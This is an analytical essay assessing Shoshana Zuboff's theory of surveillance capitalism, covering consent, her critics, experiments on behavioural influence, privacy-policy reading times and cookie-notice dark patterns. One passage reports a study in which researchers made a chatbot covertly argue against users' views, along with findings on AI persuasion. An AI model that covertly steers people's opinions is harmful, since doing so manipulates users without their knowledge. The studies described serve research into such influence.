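Zuboff argues that companies have gained the privacy that users have lost, so she thinks it is misleading to say that technology erodes privacy. She treats privacy as a right to decide what to keep secret and what to share. In this she follows the US Supreme Court justice William O. Douglas, who wrote in 1967 that privacy involves a person's choice to disclose what they believe, think and possess. When a company records this information without asking, it makes that decision itself. It can then invoke its own right to secrecy to avoid saying what it has collected.

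Zuboff's example is Street View, for which Google sent out cars to photograph streets and houses without asking residents for permission. Some of the cars collected data from private Wi-Fi networks. Google paid $7 million to settle a case brought by American states. She sees a pattern in which the company goes ahead until someone resists, then fights in court or pays a fine that is small compared with what it has gained.

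If rights have moved from people to companies, a court or legislature can move them back. Zuboff thinks the EU's Court of Justice did this in 2014, in a case brought by Mario Costeja González. A Google search for his name still led to notices about the foreclosure of his home, which he had settled years before. The court gave people a right to have some such links removed. Google's Eric Schmidt complained that the court had struck the wrong balance between a right to be forgotten and a right to know. In Zuboff's view, the court had decided that people, rather than Google, should control knowledge of their own past.

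### The un-contract and the Nest thermostat

Varian also welcomed "new contractual forms due to better monitoring". If a borrower stops making car payments, the lender can keep the car from starting and find out where to collect it. An insurer can check whether a customer drives safely before paying a claim. Varian argued that such monitoring makes new kinds of transactions possible. A lender who can easily recover a car may indeed lend to people it would otherwise turn down.

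Zuboff calls this arrangement the "un-contract". People make contracts, she argues, because they can't be certain what others will do. They rely on promises, some trust, and courts if the promises fail. Automatic enforcement removes the uncertainty and the room for judgement. A borrower who has lost a job or disputes the bill may find their car disabled before anyone has heard their side.

The un-contract is mainly about enforcement, but a company with this kind of control over a product can also use that control to make users agree to its data policy. Zuboff's example is the thermostat made by Nest, which Google owns. The thermostat senses movement and learns the household's habits. It comes with a privacy policy, terms of service and a licence agreement, under which Nest can share household data with other devices and companies. Those companies have their own terms.

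Zuboff cites a study by University of London scholars who concluded that someone buying one Nest thermostat would need to review nearly 1,000 "contracts". That figure is for an owner who uses the thermostat with Nest's whole range of connected devices and apps, so someone who uses it only for heating would have far fewer to read. Even the lower number illustrates Solove's point that people deal with too many companies to be able to protect their own privacy.

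As in the Sonos case, owners can refuse Nest's terms, but the thermostat may then stop getting the updates that keep it reliable and secure. Zuboff lists frozen pipes, failed smoke alarms and hacking as possible consequences, which are more serious than losing music, though she does not describe a case in which refusal led to any of them.

Zuboff compares Nest with the Aware Home, a research project from 2000. Its engineers also planned a house full of sensors that would track the occupants' movements and medical conditions. They concluded that the occupants should control this information, and designed the system to store it on computers the occupants wore. For Zuboff, the project shows that a smart home does not have to send its data to a company, and that Nest's design reflects a choice about how to make money.

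### Ignorance, dependence and illegitimacy

Zuboff argues that people do not know what companies do with their data, that they cannot refuse, and that the companies have no right to take the data even if people agree. She often makes these three complaints about consent without distinguishing them. In one sentence of *Caveat Usor*, for example, she writes that people use the companies' services because they lack comparable alternatives and because they do not know what the companies do.

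Zuboff doubts that companies could explain enough to fix people's ignorance about how their data is used. She calls people's control over what they share a "fiction of choice", because the information they decide about is tiny compared with what companies record and infer. This is convincing for data that people don't know they are producing, but less so as a claim about secrecy in general, since Varian was describing many of these uses in published articles by 2014. Ignorance also fits badly with the idea of a Faustian pact, because Faust knew what he was agreeing to.

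The complaint that people cannot refuse would remain even if everyone understood the terms. It calls for a different remedy from clearer terms, such as competing services with better terms or a rule that companies must serve people who refuse to share their data. The complaint may also be true of some products, such as a social network that all of someone's friends use, but false of others, such as a weather app.

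Zuboff's claim that taking the data is illegitimate is the most radical of the three, because neither better information nor better alternatives would answer it. She illustrates it by criticising proposals to give people ownership of their data. Negotiating over ownership, she writes, is like negotiating how many hours a seven-year-old may work in a factory instead of asking whether children should work there at all. Ownership would also cover only the data people provide, not the predictions companies make from that data. She also expects that poor people would be the ones to sell. In 2019, contractors working for Google offered homeless people in Atlanta $5 gift cards for scans of their faces.

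Zuboff's comparison with child labour assumes much of what she needs to prove. Most people think a child's agreement to factory work doesn't justify it, but an adult who lets a shop record their purchases in return for a discount seems to be in a different position. To treat the cases alike, she has to show that the trade in predictions does very serious harm. She believes it does, because it weakens people's ability to direct their own lives, which democracy depends on. If she is right, one user's agreement can't excuse the practice, since it harms other people too.

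This is why she calls for abolition and has little interest in better consent forms, which would still ask people to approve a practice she considers theft. In 2020 she proposed giving people a legal right to decide whether their experience becomes data at all, and banning markets in predictions of human behaviour, as societies ban markets in organs, babies and slaves. By 2022 she was arguing that regulation could not make these practices compatible with democracy. She cited research by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties on the auctions where advertisers bid to show someone an ad. These auctions exposed the average American's online activity and location 747 times a day, and the average European's 376 times. Zuboff takes this as a sign that even the strictest privacy laws only reduce the problem. A supporter of regulation could reply that halving the exposure is a considerable achievement,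 if the laws caused the difference.

Zuboff accepts some data sharing. She told Angwin (2021), in *Understanding the Threat of “Surveillance Capitalism”*, that individuals must decide what data they share, how and for what purpose, and said that she might want to contribute to research on a disease. Consent therefore still has an important place in her theory. But in the same interview she proposed making markets in predictions illegal, which would limit what people could consent to. No company could legally offer a free service paid for by predictions of users' behaviour, even to someone who understood the terms, had good alternatives and still preferred it.

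## How well does Zuboff's argument stand up to its critics?

Zuboff wants to outlaw markets in predictions because she thinks they have created a new kind of economy and given companies power over how people behave. Critics dispute both claims. Most dislike the trade in personal data as much as she does, but think she has misunderstood what makes the companies powerful. If they are right, a law based on her theory could leave much of that power in place.

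### Surveillance or ordinary competition

Evgeny Morozov, who writes about the politics of technology, reviewed *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* at length in *The Baffler* in 2019. According to *Capitalism's new clothes* (cristobalrn, 2021), a Spanish summary of the review, Morozov thinks a simpler theory explains the same facts. In this theory, technology companies need long-term profits, like all companies, and get them by growing faster than their rivals, pushing costs onto other people and using political influence. They collect data and try to change behaviour when that helps, as it does in online advertising.

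Morozov gives examples of companies that fit badly into Zuboff's scheme. Amazon uses data from its Kindle e-reader both to recommend books and to advertise. Uber did not depend on advertising and lost billions of dollars a year, but investors kept giving it money. Morozov thinks investors expected Uber to defeat its competitors and become profitable later, and that its data mattered only as far as it helped Uber do this. His theory can also explain why a company might move from advertising into cloud computing or AI if those are more profitable.

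Morozov finds two claims in Zuboff's book. The modest one is that companies such as Google and Facebook fight over data and harm their users in the process. The ambitious one is that surveillance capitalism has become the dominant form of capitalism, with its own rules. Morozov thinks Zuboff asserts the ambitious claim without proving it. When she runs out of evidence, he says, she argues in a circle by claiming that companies behave as surveillance capitalists because surveillance capitalism requires it. Zuboff does make the ambitious claim. In an article on the same subject, she wrote that the practice had spread "from Silicon Valley to every economic sector" (Zuboff, 2019). Breckenridge (2020) also thought her main hypotheses were still speculative at the end of the book.

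In a later essay, *Critique of Techno-Feudal Reason*, Morozov questions whether user data explain Google's profits. He compares Google with Spotify, which also offers a free service with advertisements, although most of its income comes from subscribers. Spotify lost $810 million in 2020, while Google's parent company earned $41 billion. But Spotify had spent $10 billion on music licences between 2006 and 2018, whereas Google indexes other people's websites for free. The two businesses are too different for the comparison to show how much Google's data are worth, but it does suggest that Zuboff should have considered other sources of profit, including the work of Google's engineers and of everyone who writes for the web.

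Zuboff could accept most of Morozov's criticism. Her theory can explain why Google in particular chose to photograph streets and profile its users, which a theory that applies to every company cannot. Her complaint about consent also doesn't depend on how much of the profit comes from data. If a shop earned a tenth of its income from stolen goods, the owners of those goods could still demand them back. Morozov's economic argument doesn't settle whether companies do take the data wrongly. But it considerably weakens her claim that a new economic order has replaced the old one.

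Morozov also questions Zuboff's moral position. She contrasts surveillance capitalism with "advocacy-oriented capitalism", in which companies use technology to give individual customers what they want. Her main example is Apple in the iPod years. But these companies also record what their customers do, and Zuboff objects only when they use the records for something other than improving the service. Morozov concludes that her real concern is the manipulation of behaviour. Zuboff could reply that taking data without permission is wrong whatever the company does with it, but then she would also have to object to Google's early use of search logs to improve its results. Because she accepts that use, her argument relies heavily on the harm that companies later do with the data.

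The choice of theory has political consequences too. Morozov worries that Zuboff's focus on fairness between companies and their users draws attention away from the people who work for those companies or produce what those companies use. The Nation's *At the Frontiers of Surveillance Capitalism* argues that by ignoring older forms of exploitation, she leads readers away from the best ways to resist the new ones. Holmes (2019), writing from the left on a mailing list, thought Morozov's review was unfair. He agreed that Zuboff had little understanding of present-day politics, but he found much more technical analysis and theory in her book than the review would lead a reader to expect.

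### Monopoly and lock-in

Cory Doctorow, a novelist and digital rights campaigner, replied to Zuboff in a short book, *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism*. In his summary, published by Boing Boing (2020), he says he shares her alarm but thinks she gives the companies far too much credit. He doesn't believe they have used big data to build a "mind-control ray". He argues that people believe a search engine's wrong answers because it dominates the market and they rarely see other answers. He adds that an industry of four or five large companies can agree on the policies it wants and has the money to get them.

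Doctorow is particularly concerned about lock-in, which lets a company decide how people use a device after they buy it, who can repair it and when they have to throw it away. Apple alone decides which apps can run on an iPhone. He writes that the Chinese government noticed this and ordered Apple to remove apps that gave people privacy from the state. The example is awkward for Zuboff, who admires Apple as an alternative to Google. It shows that a company can have great power over its customers without earning its money from predictions about them.

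His remedy is to enforce the laws against monopoly. Zuboff doubts that this would be enough, because breaking up two surveillance capitalists might produce ten. Her reply is a good one if the new companies would all earn money the same way.

The Sonos case supports Doctorow's argument about lock-in more than his argument about monopoly, because the company's power over owners came from its control of updates. For social networks, market share matters much more. Zuboff's later work is closer to Doctorow's on this point. In 2022, she described the largest technology companies as having "oligopolistic control" over most digital information and communication. Zuboff and Doctorow still disagree about whether more competition would solve the problem.

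Kapczynski, in *The Law of Informational Capitalism*, makes a related complaint about inequality. Zuboff says little about Amazon's power over its workers, or over the merchants who sell through its website while Amazon watches their sales and competes with them. Merchants are more exposed to this kind of power than shoppers, because they may lose their businesses if they reject Amazon's terms, while shoppers only have to shop elsewhere.

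### The law behind the terms

Zuboff writes that lawlessness "has been a critical success factor" for surveillance capitalism. Kapczynski, who teaches law at Yale, disagrees because the companies depend on law for their power. Contract law supports their terms of service, trade secrecy protects their methods, and other rules shield them from responsibility for what their users post. Companies have also tried to stop legislatures from changing these laws. They argue that their data are property, which the US Constitution protects from the government, and that data brokers are exercising their right to free speech. They have also sought favourable rules in international agreements.

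Zuboff could answer that she means laws that restrain companies. In 2022 she wrote that surveillance capitalism is what happened "when US democracy stood down". Both accounts can be true, since American legislators passed few limits on data collection while courts kept enforcing contracts. But Kapczynski's account is more useful for understanding forced consent. A click on "I agree" binds people only because the law gives it that effect, so a legislature could reduce the effect without banning a whole industry.

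Mitchell thinks Zuboff exaggerates how much effect clicking to accept terms has. He objects to her claim that companies can change their terms at any time without users' knowledge or consent. American courts, he replies, still require both sides to do something that shows agreement, and a company has to keep good enough records to prove that its users did. He points to the emails people receive whenever a service changes its terms, which he says companies wouldn't send if they could make new terms binding without telling anyone. Courts also often find ways to avoid enforcing terms that go too far, and in many of the important cases about online agreements they have refused to force users into private arbitration.

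This is a useful correction about the law, but it gives users less protection than it may seem to. A company can begin collecting data as soon as someone accepts its policy, and most people will never ask a judge whether their acceptance was valid. A company can also treat merely continuing to use a product as agreement, as with Sonos and Nest.

Mitchell doesn't want everyone to read terms of service, even short and clear ones. He points out that people seldom read their mortgages or employment contracts either. They rely on others having signed similar documents without coming to harm, which works as long as the document really is similar. In his example, a Black family buying a home in America in 1950 might expect an ordinary mortgage and instead receive a contract that let the seller evict them and keep all their payments the first time they paid late.

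Mitchell proposes branded standard terms to make such differences easier to notice. Any website could use a name such as "Turnstile" if it adopted the terms under that name word for word. People would learn to trust the name, much as they trust a safety mark on a toaster without reading the technical standard behind it. A small new website could then offer terms that its visitors already knew. This could do a lot to help people understand what they accept, but little to give them a choice. If a dominant social network kept its own terms, its members would understand more precisely what they were accepting but would still have to accept it. Mitchell says the idea depends on competition.

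Other legal objections concern what Zuboff leaves out. *Economies of Surveillance*, a review in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that she gives little attention to the benefits of data-driven services. It also warns that state control of the data economy could threaten liberty and democracy, particularly because governments and companies often have overlapping interests in the data. Zuboff's answer on benefits is that people are entitled to the services without the surveillance, but this is harder to apply to services funded by advertising.

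### How Bosch presents its connected products

Google could build its business before most people knew what it was doing with their data, but a company that adds data collection to vacuum cleaners or heating systems today has to persuade customers who can still buy ordinary ones. To study how the German manufacturer Bosch does this, Borchers (2025), in *The Internet of Things Presents*, analysed 22 videos from the company's #LikeABosch advertising campaign, which ran from 2019 and had over 150 million YouTube views by early 2024.

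Convenience is the most common promise in the videos, appearing in 17 of them, followed by sustainability in 11, efficiency in 8, social status in 7 and safety in 6. In one, a man drops eggshells on his kitchen floor so that a robot vacuum can clean them up. Only one video, about factories, mentions data. It shows small white clouds forming a face in a blue sky while a song rhymes "data cloud" with "makes me proud".

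Borchers compares the videos with what Bosch says elsewhere. At a trade show in 2019, two senior managers promised users "full transparency and control" over their data, and said data would not leave the home against the user's wishes. But according to the privacy notice for a Bosch app that controls household devices, the app uses an advertising identifier and works with an analytics company that helps to show people relevant advertisements in other companies' apps. People can limit the use of the identifier, but Bosch warns that they "may not be able to use all the functions" if they do. This is a mild form of forced consent, and a vague one, because Bosch does not specify which functions they would lose.

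Borchers sees the campaign as a way to distract customers from the data collection. The videos alone are weak evidence of that, since most vacuum cleaner advertisements are about clean floors. The difference between the managers' promise and the privacy notice is stronger evidence. Borchers also starts from Zuboff's theory and calls Bosch a surveillance capitalist, so his study isn't an independent test of her theory. He shows that an old manufacturing company collects data its products don't need and uses some of that data for advertising. That supports Zuboff's account of behavioural surplus, but Morozov would also expect it from a company looking for new ways to make money.

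### Can companies change what people do?

Much of Zuboff's evidence that companies can control behaviour comes from their own executives and engineers. People who sell influence have a reason to exaggerate it, and Kapczynski advises caution about such statements. Experiments are better evidence, but they have to be large because the effects are often very small. Facebook ran very large ones on its own users in the early 2010s.

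On the day of the 2010 US congressional elections, Facebook showed about 60 million adult users a message encouraging them to vote, with pictures of friends who said they had already voted. Much smaller groups saw the message without the pictures, or no message at all. Robert Bond, James Fowler and colleagues, who published the results in 2012, checked public voting records for about six million people. Those who saw the pictures were about 0.4 percentage points more likely to vote than those who saw no message, while the message without pictures had no measurable effect on voting. The researchers estimated that the experiment produced about 340,000 extra votes, most of them because friends influenced each other.

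The effect depended on personal data, because Facebook needed to know who people's friends were. But almost everyone received the same kind of message, so Facebook didn't need a psychological profile or a prediction about each person. The experiment mainly shows what a company can achieve by reaching a very large number of people at once. One real danger is that a company that knew its users' politics could show such a message only to people likely to vote for one party.

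The emotional contagion experiment, which Adam Kramer and two colleagues published in 2014, involved 689,003 users. For one week in 2012, Facebook hid some positive posts from certain users' feeds and some negative posts from others'. People who saw fewer positive posts then used about one fewer positive word per thousand in what they wrote. The largest effects were tiny, about 0.02 standard deviations, and a change in word choice may not reflect a change in how someone feels. Facebook needed control of the feed to do this, but it did not need to know anything about individual users.

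Psychologically matched advertising is a more direct test of Zuboff's theory. In 2017, Sandra Matz and colleagues reported experiments that estimated traits such as extraversion from people's Facebook "likes", then showed them advertisements written for that type of person. Matching raised purchases by up to about 50 percent, but very few people bought anything with or without it. According to figures that Kapczynski cites, matching produced about one additional purchase for every 7,700 people targeted. An effect of that size in an election would change a few hundred votes in a whole state.

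Even these small effects may be overestimates. Kapczynski reports the criticism that the researchers did not assign people to advertisements at random, so differences in age or sex could explain some of the result. Other critics noted that only two of five experiments had worked, and that some of the advertisements may have been better than others. One extra sale among thousands of people can still be worthwhile for a company that advertises to millions, but an effect that small gives the company very little control over any one person.

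Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and colleagues ran an experiment with 36,906 people on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram, removing political advertisements from some users' feeds for the six weeks before the 2020 US presidential election. This had no detectable effect on what people knew about politics, how they felt about the candidates or whether they voted. Campaigns had used personal data to target many of these advertisements, mostly at their own supporters. If that targeting had given them strong control over voters, removing the advertisements should have had a detectable effect. But voters were also hearing about this election from many other sources, so advertising for a little-known candidate or a new product might work better.

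Chatbots could be more persuasive than advertisements, because they can answer a person's objections and talk to the same person every day. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for ordinary tasks. After four weeks, some participants' chatbots began to argue against their views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other participants kept an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

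Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, too small a change to distinguish from no effect. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. A more sensitive measure that combined three questions did detect an effect of the covert persuasion, about a tenth as large as the open conversation's.

The covertly persuasive chatbot had few chances to argue its case. It raised basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and four in ten participants in that group never encountered the subject, even though Velez and colleagues had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Hearing the argument more often did not seem to help, since participants whose earlier conversations offered the most openings heard it more than twice as often as those whose conversations offered the fewest, but were no more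 persuaded. Participants also rated the covertly persuasive chatbot as more biased than the ordinary one and were less willing to keep using it.

This result is a problem for Zuboff's idea of instrumentarian power, which is supposed to work without people noticing. The chatbot had regular contact with its users, information about their opinions on the subject and a hidden purpose, but it had very little effect. The experiment did not compare a chatbot that had detailed information about its users with one that had none, so it can't show how much personal data add to the effect. Velez and colleagues cite other research in which targeting political messages at particular kinds of people also had modest effects.

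Hidden influence worked better when people were already discussing the subject. In a separate test, the researchers paid participants to talk to the chatbot about social media and instructed it to give some of them a favourable view. The attitudes of those given the favourable view moved by 0.17 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the covert argument about basic income, and more than half of the change remained three weeks later. A company may therefore influence people more by slanting its answers to their questions than by trying to change the subject.

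*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) shows how strong open persuasion can be. Across 18,978 conversations, AI systems changed people's opinions more than professional canvassers or elite debaters, including former world champions. AI was also more than three times as effective as the canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. The AI systems wrote about 294 words per message, compared with 54 for the debaters, and filled them with checkable claims. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, its advantage over debaters who had trained against it disappeared.

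An AI system can strongly influence people it has no data about by making a large number of claims to them. This kind of influence therefore doesn't require the mass collection of behavioural data that Zuboff describes, and banning that collection wouldn't prevent it. But when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the effect of AI on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9. A company that wanted a lasting effect might have to keep persuading people, which would work only if they kept listening.

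### If the influence is weak

These experiments test particular messages over days or weeks. They can't rule out larger effects from years of use, or in experiments that companies have never published. Kapczynski doubts that behavioural advertising is powerful now, but still thinks it would be foolish to dismiss the danger, because the technology will improve. Small effects can also matter when a company reaches tens of millions of people or an election is close. But the published evidence does not support the idea that companies can use personal data to make individuals do what the companies want.

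The opening steps of Zuboff's argument don't depend on companies being able to change people's behaviour. Companies can collect behavioural surplus and sell predictions while having little influence over what people do. A shoe shop gains from reaching someone who is about to buy running shoes, even if that person had decided to buy a pair before seeing the advertisement. This doesn't settle how much such predictions are worth, but companies have a reason to collect more data as long as better predictions earn them more money.

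Her claims about unequal knowledge also hold up. A file that is useless for changing people's opinions may still be dangerous. Doctorow worries that governments and others could use these files to compromise people who oppose them, which only requires the information to be accurate. Remote control of products doesn't rely on persuasion either. A lender that can stop a car from starting has power over the driver whatever the driver thinks or wants.

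The case for abolition is harder to defend. If the trade in predictions mostly helps companies decide who sees which advertisement, Zuboff's comparison with child labour and slavery is much too strong, and she has less reason to override the choice of an informed adult who accepts the trade. She would need to rely more on other harms, such as leaks, discrimination and the loss of privacy itself, which stricter rules might reduce without a ban.

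Her complaint that people cannot refuse is almost unaffected. Someone who has to accept a data policy to keep a speaker working has lost the same choice whether the company uses the data to change their behaviour, uses it to sell them shoes or does nothing with it.

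## How far do clicks reflect what people know and want?

Clicks show what people want only if people have some idea of what they are accepting, and if those who wanted something else would click differently. Research gives good reason to doubt both. This weakens a company's argument that losing the choice to refuse can't matter much to people because almost everyone accepts its policy. But the research also gives less support than campaigners sometimes suggest to the view that nearly everyone wants to refuse.

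### How long the policies take to read

In a passage that Mitchell quotes, Zuboff writes that reading all the privacy policies a person encounters in a year would take 76 full workdays, a figure she credits to two researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. This famous figure is about two and a half times too high.

In 2008, McDonald and Cranor, in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*, measured the policies of 75 popular websites. The shortest had 144 words and the longest 7,669, with a median of 2,514. At 250 words a minute, a typical speed for someone with a high school education, the median policy takes about ten minutes. The market research company Nielsen had weekly and monthly counts of the websites Americans visited but no yearly count, so McDonald and Cranor estimated one, allowing for repeat visits. They arrived at 1,462 websites a year. The rest is multiplication:

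1,462 policies × 10 minutes = 14,620 minutes, or about 244 hours

That is roughly 30 eight-hour working days, as New Hampshire Public Radio (2012) also reported. The figure of 76 appeared in an article by Alexis Madrigal in *The Atlantic*, which Time's *You'd Need 76 Work Days to Read All Your Privacy Policies* quotes. Madrigal also gave the total as 25 full days. The mistake was probably dividing 14,620 minutes by 24 instead of 60, which gives 609 "hours", or about 76 working days or 25 full days. Madrigal's article has the correct national total of 53.8 billion hours, which is about 243 hours for each of the 221 million Americans then online.

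McDonald and Cranor mistakenly write in their conclusion that reading the policies takes 201 hours a year, although their calculations give 244, with a range from 181 to 304. The number of websites is the least certain part of the estimate, because they assume that people keep finding new sites at much the same rate all year, and because some sites with the same owner share a policy.

Even the correct figure, 40 minutes a day, is far more than most people would spend reading policies. Americans then spent about 72 minutes a day online. Looking only for particular facts doesn't save much time either. When McDonald and Cranor asked 212 people to answer five questions about a policy, finding the company's street address took about six minutes, and answering all five typically took between 18 and 26 minutes, depending on the policy.

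Terms of service and privacy policies can now take hours to read. Obar (2024), in *Unpacking "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"*, measured those of 70 digital services. Reading both documents took at least an hour for 57 of the services and at least two hours for 34. Those of TELUS, a Canadian telecommunications company, totaled 123,049 words and took more than ten hours to read.

### The first-born child

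Obar had earlier tested whether people read these documents at all. He and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 communication students to sign up for and evaluate a new social network called NameDrop, which did not exist. That's Nonsense's *Social media users tricked into giving up firstborn child* describes its terms as LinkedIn's with some additions, including a clause under which users gave up their first-born child in exchange for access. Another addition let the company share users' data with the National Security Agency, a US intelligence agency.

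According to *It's Worse than We Suspected* in the Slippery Rock Gazette, 74 percent of the students skipped the privacy policy. Those who opened it spent an average of 73 seconds on a text that should have taken 30 minutes, and 51 seconds on terms of service that should have taken 16 minutes. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch concluded that 98 percent had missed the clause about the child.

That last figure depends on treating students as having missed the clause if they did not mention it when asked about their concerns, so a few may have seen it and taken it for a joke. The students also thought they were helping a university evaluate a website, and may have trusted the site more than they would trust a stranger's. But the reading times leave little doubt that hardly anyone could have understood the documents. The students had an opportunity to do so only in that they were free to read for 46 minutes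 before trying the website.

People's beliefs about the policies they skip are often vague or wrong. In a survey for Me2B Alliance's *Consumer Perception of Legal Policies in Digital Technology* (2022), 66 percent of respondents said privacy policies protect the business and 50 percent said they protect the consumer. For terms of service, the figures were 68 and 35 percent. In 2023 Joseph Turow and colleagues gave about 2,000 American adults a 17-item true-or-false quiz on companies' data practices and the law, and 77 percent got nine or fewer right.

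### The privacy paradox

Someone who never reads a policy may still care about privacy. In surveys most people say they do, yet many give up personal information for small rewards or a little convenience. Researchers call this the privacy paradox. One explanation is that behaviour shows what people value more reliably than survey answers do. If so, Varian is right that people are content with the exchange, and there is less reason to worry about forced consent.

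Susan Athey, Christian Catalini and Catherine Tucker reported some of the best-known evidence for this view in 2017. They studied 3,108 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who were taking part in a bitcoin giveaway. The researchers asked the students for their friends' email addresses, and offered a randomly chosen half of them a free pizza to share with those friends. Students offered the pizza were less likely to protect their friends by giving false addresses, even if they had said they cared a lot about privacy.

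The pizza offer shows how little it takes to get data, but it doesn't cleanly measure how much people value their own privacy, because the addresses belonged to the students' friends, who had no say. This is a data externality, in which one person's disclosure affects what others can learn about someone else. The students also had to choose a digital wallet for their bitcoin, and the wallets differed in how well they protected privacy. Many students took one near the top of the list, whatever they had said about privacy beforehand.

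Alessandro Acquisti, Leslie John and George Loewenstein had found something similar in an experiment with gift cards, published in 2013. They gave shoppers at an American mall either an anonymous $10 card or a $12 card whose purchases the researchers could link to the shopper's name. Each shopper could then swap their card for the other kind. Of those who started with the anonymous card, 52 percent kept it, turning down an extra $2. Of those who started with the $12 card, only about 10 percent gave up $2 to become anonymous.

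Both groups chose between the same two cards, so if people had a settled price for this kind of privacy, the card they held first should not have mattered. Other shoppers chose without already holding a card, and more of them picked the anonymous card when it was the first option.

This is a serious problem for inferring preferences from behaviour. An observer who saw only the second group would conclude that shoppers cared very little about anonymity, while one who saw only the first would conclude that most cared enough to pay for it. Users of digital products are usually in the second group's position, because the company has already set the product to collect data and they have to give something up to stop it.

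### Resignation

Turow, Michael Hennessy and Nora Draper proposed another explanation in 2015. They thought many people give up their data because they see no way of keeping it, and called this resignation. In their telephone survey of 1,506 American adults, 84 percent wanted control over what marketers could learn about them online, and 65 percent had come to accept that they had little of it. The researchers classed the 58 percent who agreed with both statements as resigned. Only a small minority thought a discount was a fair exchange for letting a company collect information without their knowledge.

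People who knew more about marketers' practices were more likely to be resigned. This casts doubt on the idea that people accept data collection only because they don't understand it, and on the hope that clearer notices would lead many of them to refuse. It also fits poorly with Varian's idea of a satisfied customer. But the survey's questions were weak tests, because people can say they want control in a telephone interview without giving anything up, and few would call it fair for a company to collect information about them without their knowledge.

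Later surveys have found similar attitudes. When the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,101 American adults in May 2023, 67 percent said they understood little or nothing about what companies did with their data, and 61 percent doubted that anything they did to manage their privacy would make much difference. More than half said they often agreed to privacy policies without reading them.

Resigned and indifferent people click the same button, so we cannot tell from the number of acceptances how many there are of each. Surveys can suggest an answer, but a better test is to let people refuse easily and without penalty, and see how many do. Apple did this on a very large scale when it made iPhone apps ask for permission to track people. Researchers have tested the idea on websites with cookie notices.

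### Cookie notices

A cookie is a small file that a website stores in a visitor's browser. Some cookies keep a shopping basket or a login working, and others let advertising companies recognise the same person on many websites. EU law requires consent for tracking cookies, and notices asking for it multiplied after the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, took effect in 2018.

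Many consent notices use dark patterns, interface designs that steer people to a choice they would not otherwise make. Common ones are a bright "Accept" button beside a grey link, a refusal option hidden behind "Settings", and pre-ticked boxes. In *(Un)informed Consent*, Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019) examined 1,000 notices from popular European websites and found such steering in 57 percent of them. About 86 percent offered no real choice because they contained only information or a button for agreeing.

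Utz and colleagues then tested different notices on 82,890 visitors to a German shopping website. The visitors did not know they were in an experiment, and the website respected their choices. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues studied 40 volunteers in the United States. A browser extension showed the volunteers consent screens in eight designs on websites they were visiting anyway, and the researchers told them to answer as they preferred.

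| Change to the notice | People measured | Effect on acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes ticked in advance instead of left empty | Utz and colleagues: visitors who made a choice | From 0.16% to 83.55% |
| The same change | Users of about 2,000 websites with notices from the company Cookiebot | From 5.59% to 98.84% |
| "Accept" highlighted, with no button for declining | Utz and colleagues: all mobile visitors | From 39.2% to 50.8% |
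| "Reject all" removed from the first page | Nouwens and colleagues: answers from volunteers | Up by 22 to 23 percentage points |
| Separate choices for purposes or companies added to the first page | Nouwens and colleagues: answers from volunteers | Down by 8 to 20 percentage points |

Hiding the option to refuse worked because people hardly ever looked for it. In the experiment by Nouwens and colleagues, 93 percent of interactions never went beyond the first page of the consent notice. Most of the volunteers were young, well educated and recruited through a university mailing list, largely in computer science, so they were probably better than most people at finding a hidden setting. Whether the notice blocked the website or sat in a strip beside it made no difference to people's answers, though they ignored the strip far more often.

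On the German website, by contrast, more people accepted when the notice had a button for declining than when it offered only an unhighlighted "Accept". The two studies measured acceptance differently. Utz and colleagues included everyone who ignored the notice, while Nouwens and colleagues counted only the answers people gave. The German notice was easy to ignore because it did not block the page, and the single "Accept" was a plain text link. A notice can therefore gain acceptances by drawing attention as well as by making refusal difficult. Its position on the screen also affected how many people responded. In one comparison on the German website, 37 percent of visitors responded to a notice in the bottom left corner, but only 3 percent to a bar along the top.

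Clicks on a consent notice are weak evidence of whether people want tracking, because they vary so much with the notice's layout. The huge effect of pre-ticked boxes does not show that almost nobody wants tracking, although it is often read that way. When the boxes were empty, only 0.16 percent of visitors accepted everything, or about two people out of 1,239. Most of the others probably pressed the button to get rid of the notice, just as most people did when the boxes were ticked. When the same website offered two equally prominent buttons, more visitors accepted than declined. Its visitors can therefore appear almost unanimously for tracking, almost unanimously against it or somewhat in favour, depending on the notice.

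Utz and colleagues asked visitors to a website why they had clicked on its consent notice. Of the 61 who answered, 44 said the notice annoyed them, 16 thought the website would not work otherwise, and 11 wanted to protect their privacy. When asked what would happen if someone declined, 28 of 94 people expected to lose access to the website and another 17 expected parts of it to stop working, although neither was true of this website. A further 12 thought declining would change nothing. Very few visitors answered the survey, so these proportions may not hold for the rest. Still, some people evidently felt forced to consent when they were free to refuse, perhaps because of their experience with other websites.

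Nouwens and colleagues showed their volunteers a summary of their own answers and asked whether it matched their ideal settings. They report that for 25 people it did not, but 11 of those 25 "somewhat agreed" that it did, and only 11 disagreed at all. Resignation and confusion are common, but some people don't mind accepting. Four who had accepted every time were content with their choices and said they were generally apathetic about privacy or wanted the window to go away.

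Notices can also lead people to share less than they would like. *EU data processing consent reform must account market incentives*, from the Brussels economics research institute Bruegel, reports work by Farronato and colleagues (2025). They found that many people had mixed preferences, and that the quick choice between sharing everything and sharing nothing pushed some of them to share too much and others too little. They think people would be better off if they could set their preferences once for all websites.

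Most websites have been slow to offer even an equal choice between accepting and rejecting. Nouwens and colleagues checked 680 popular British websites in 2019 against three minimum conditions: people had to take a clear action to agree, rejecting everything had to be as easy as accepting it, and no optional boxes could be ticked in advance. Only 11.8 percent met all three, and half had no button for rejecting everything. By 2025, across more than 250,000 popular websites in 31 European countries, 67 percent used consent screens but only 15 percent met minimum conditions, mostly because the option to reject was missing.

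### When refusing costs money

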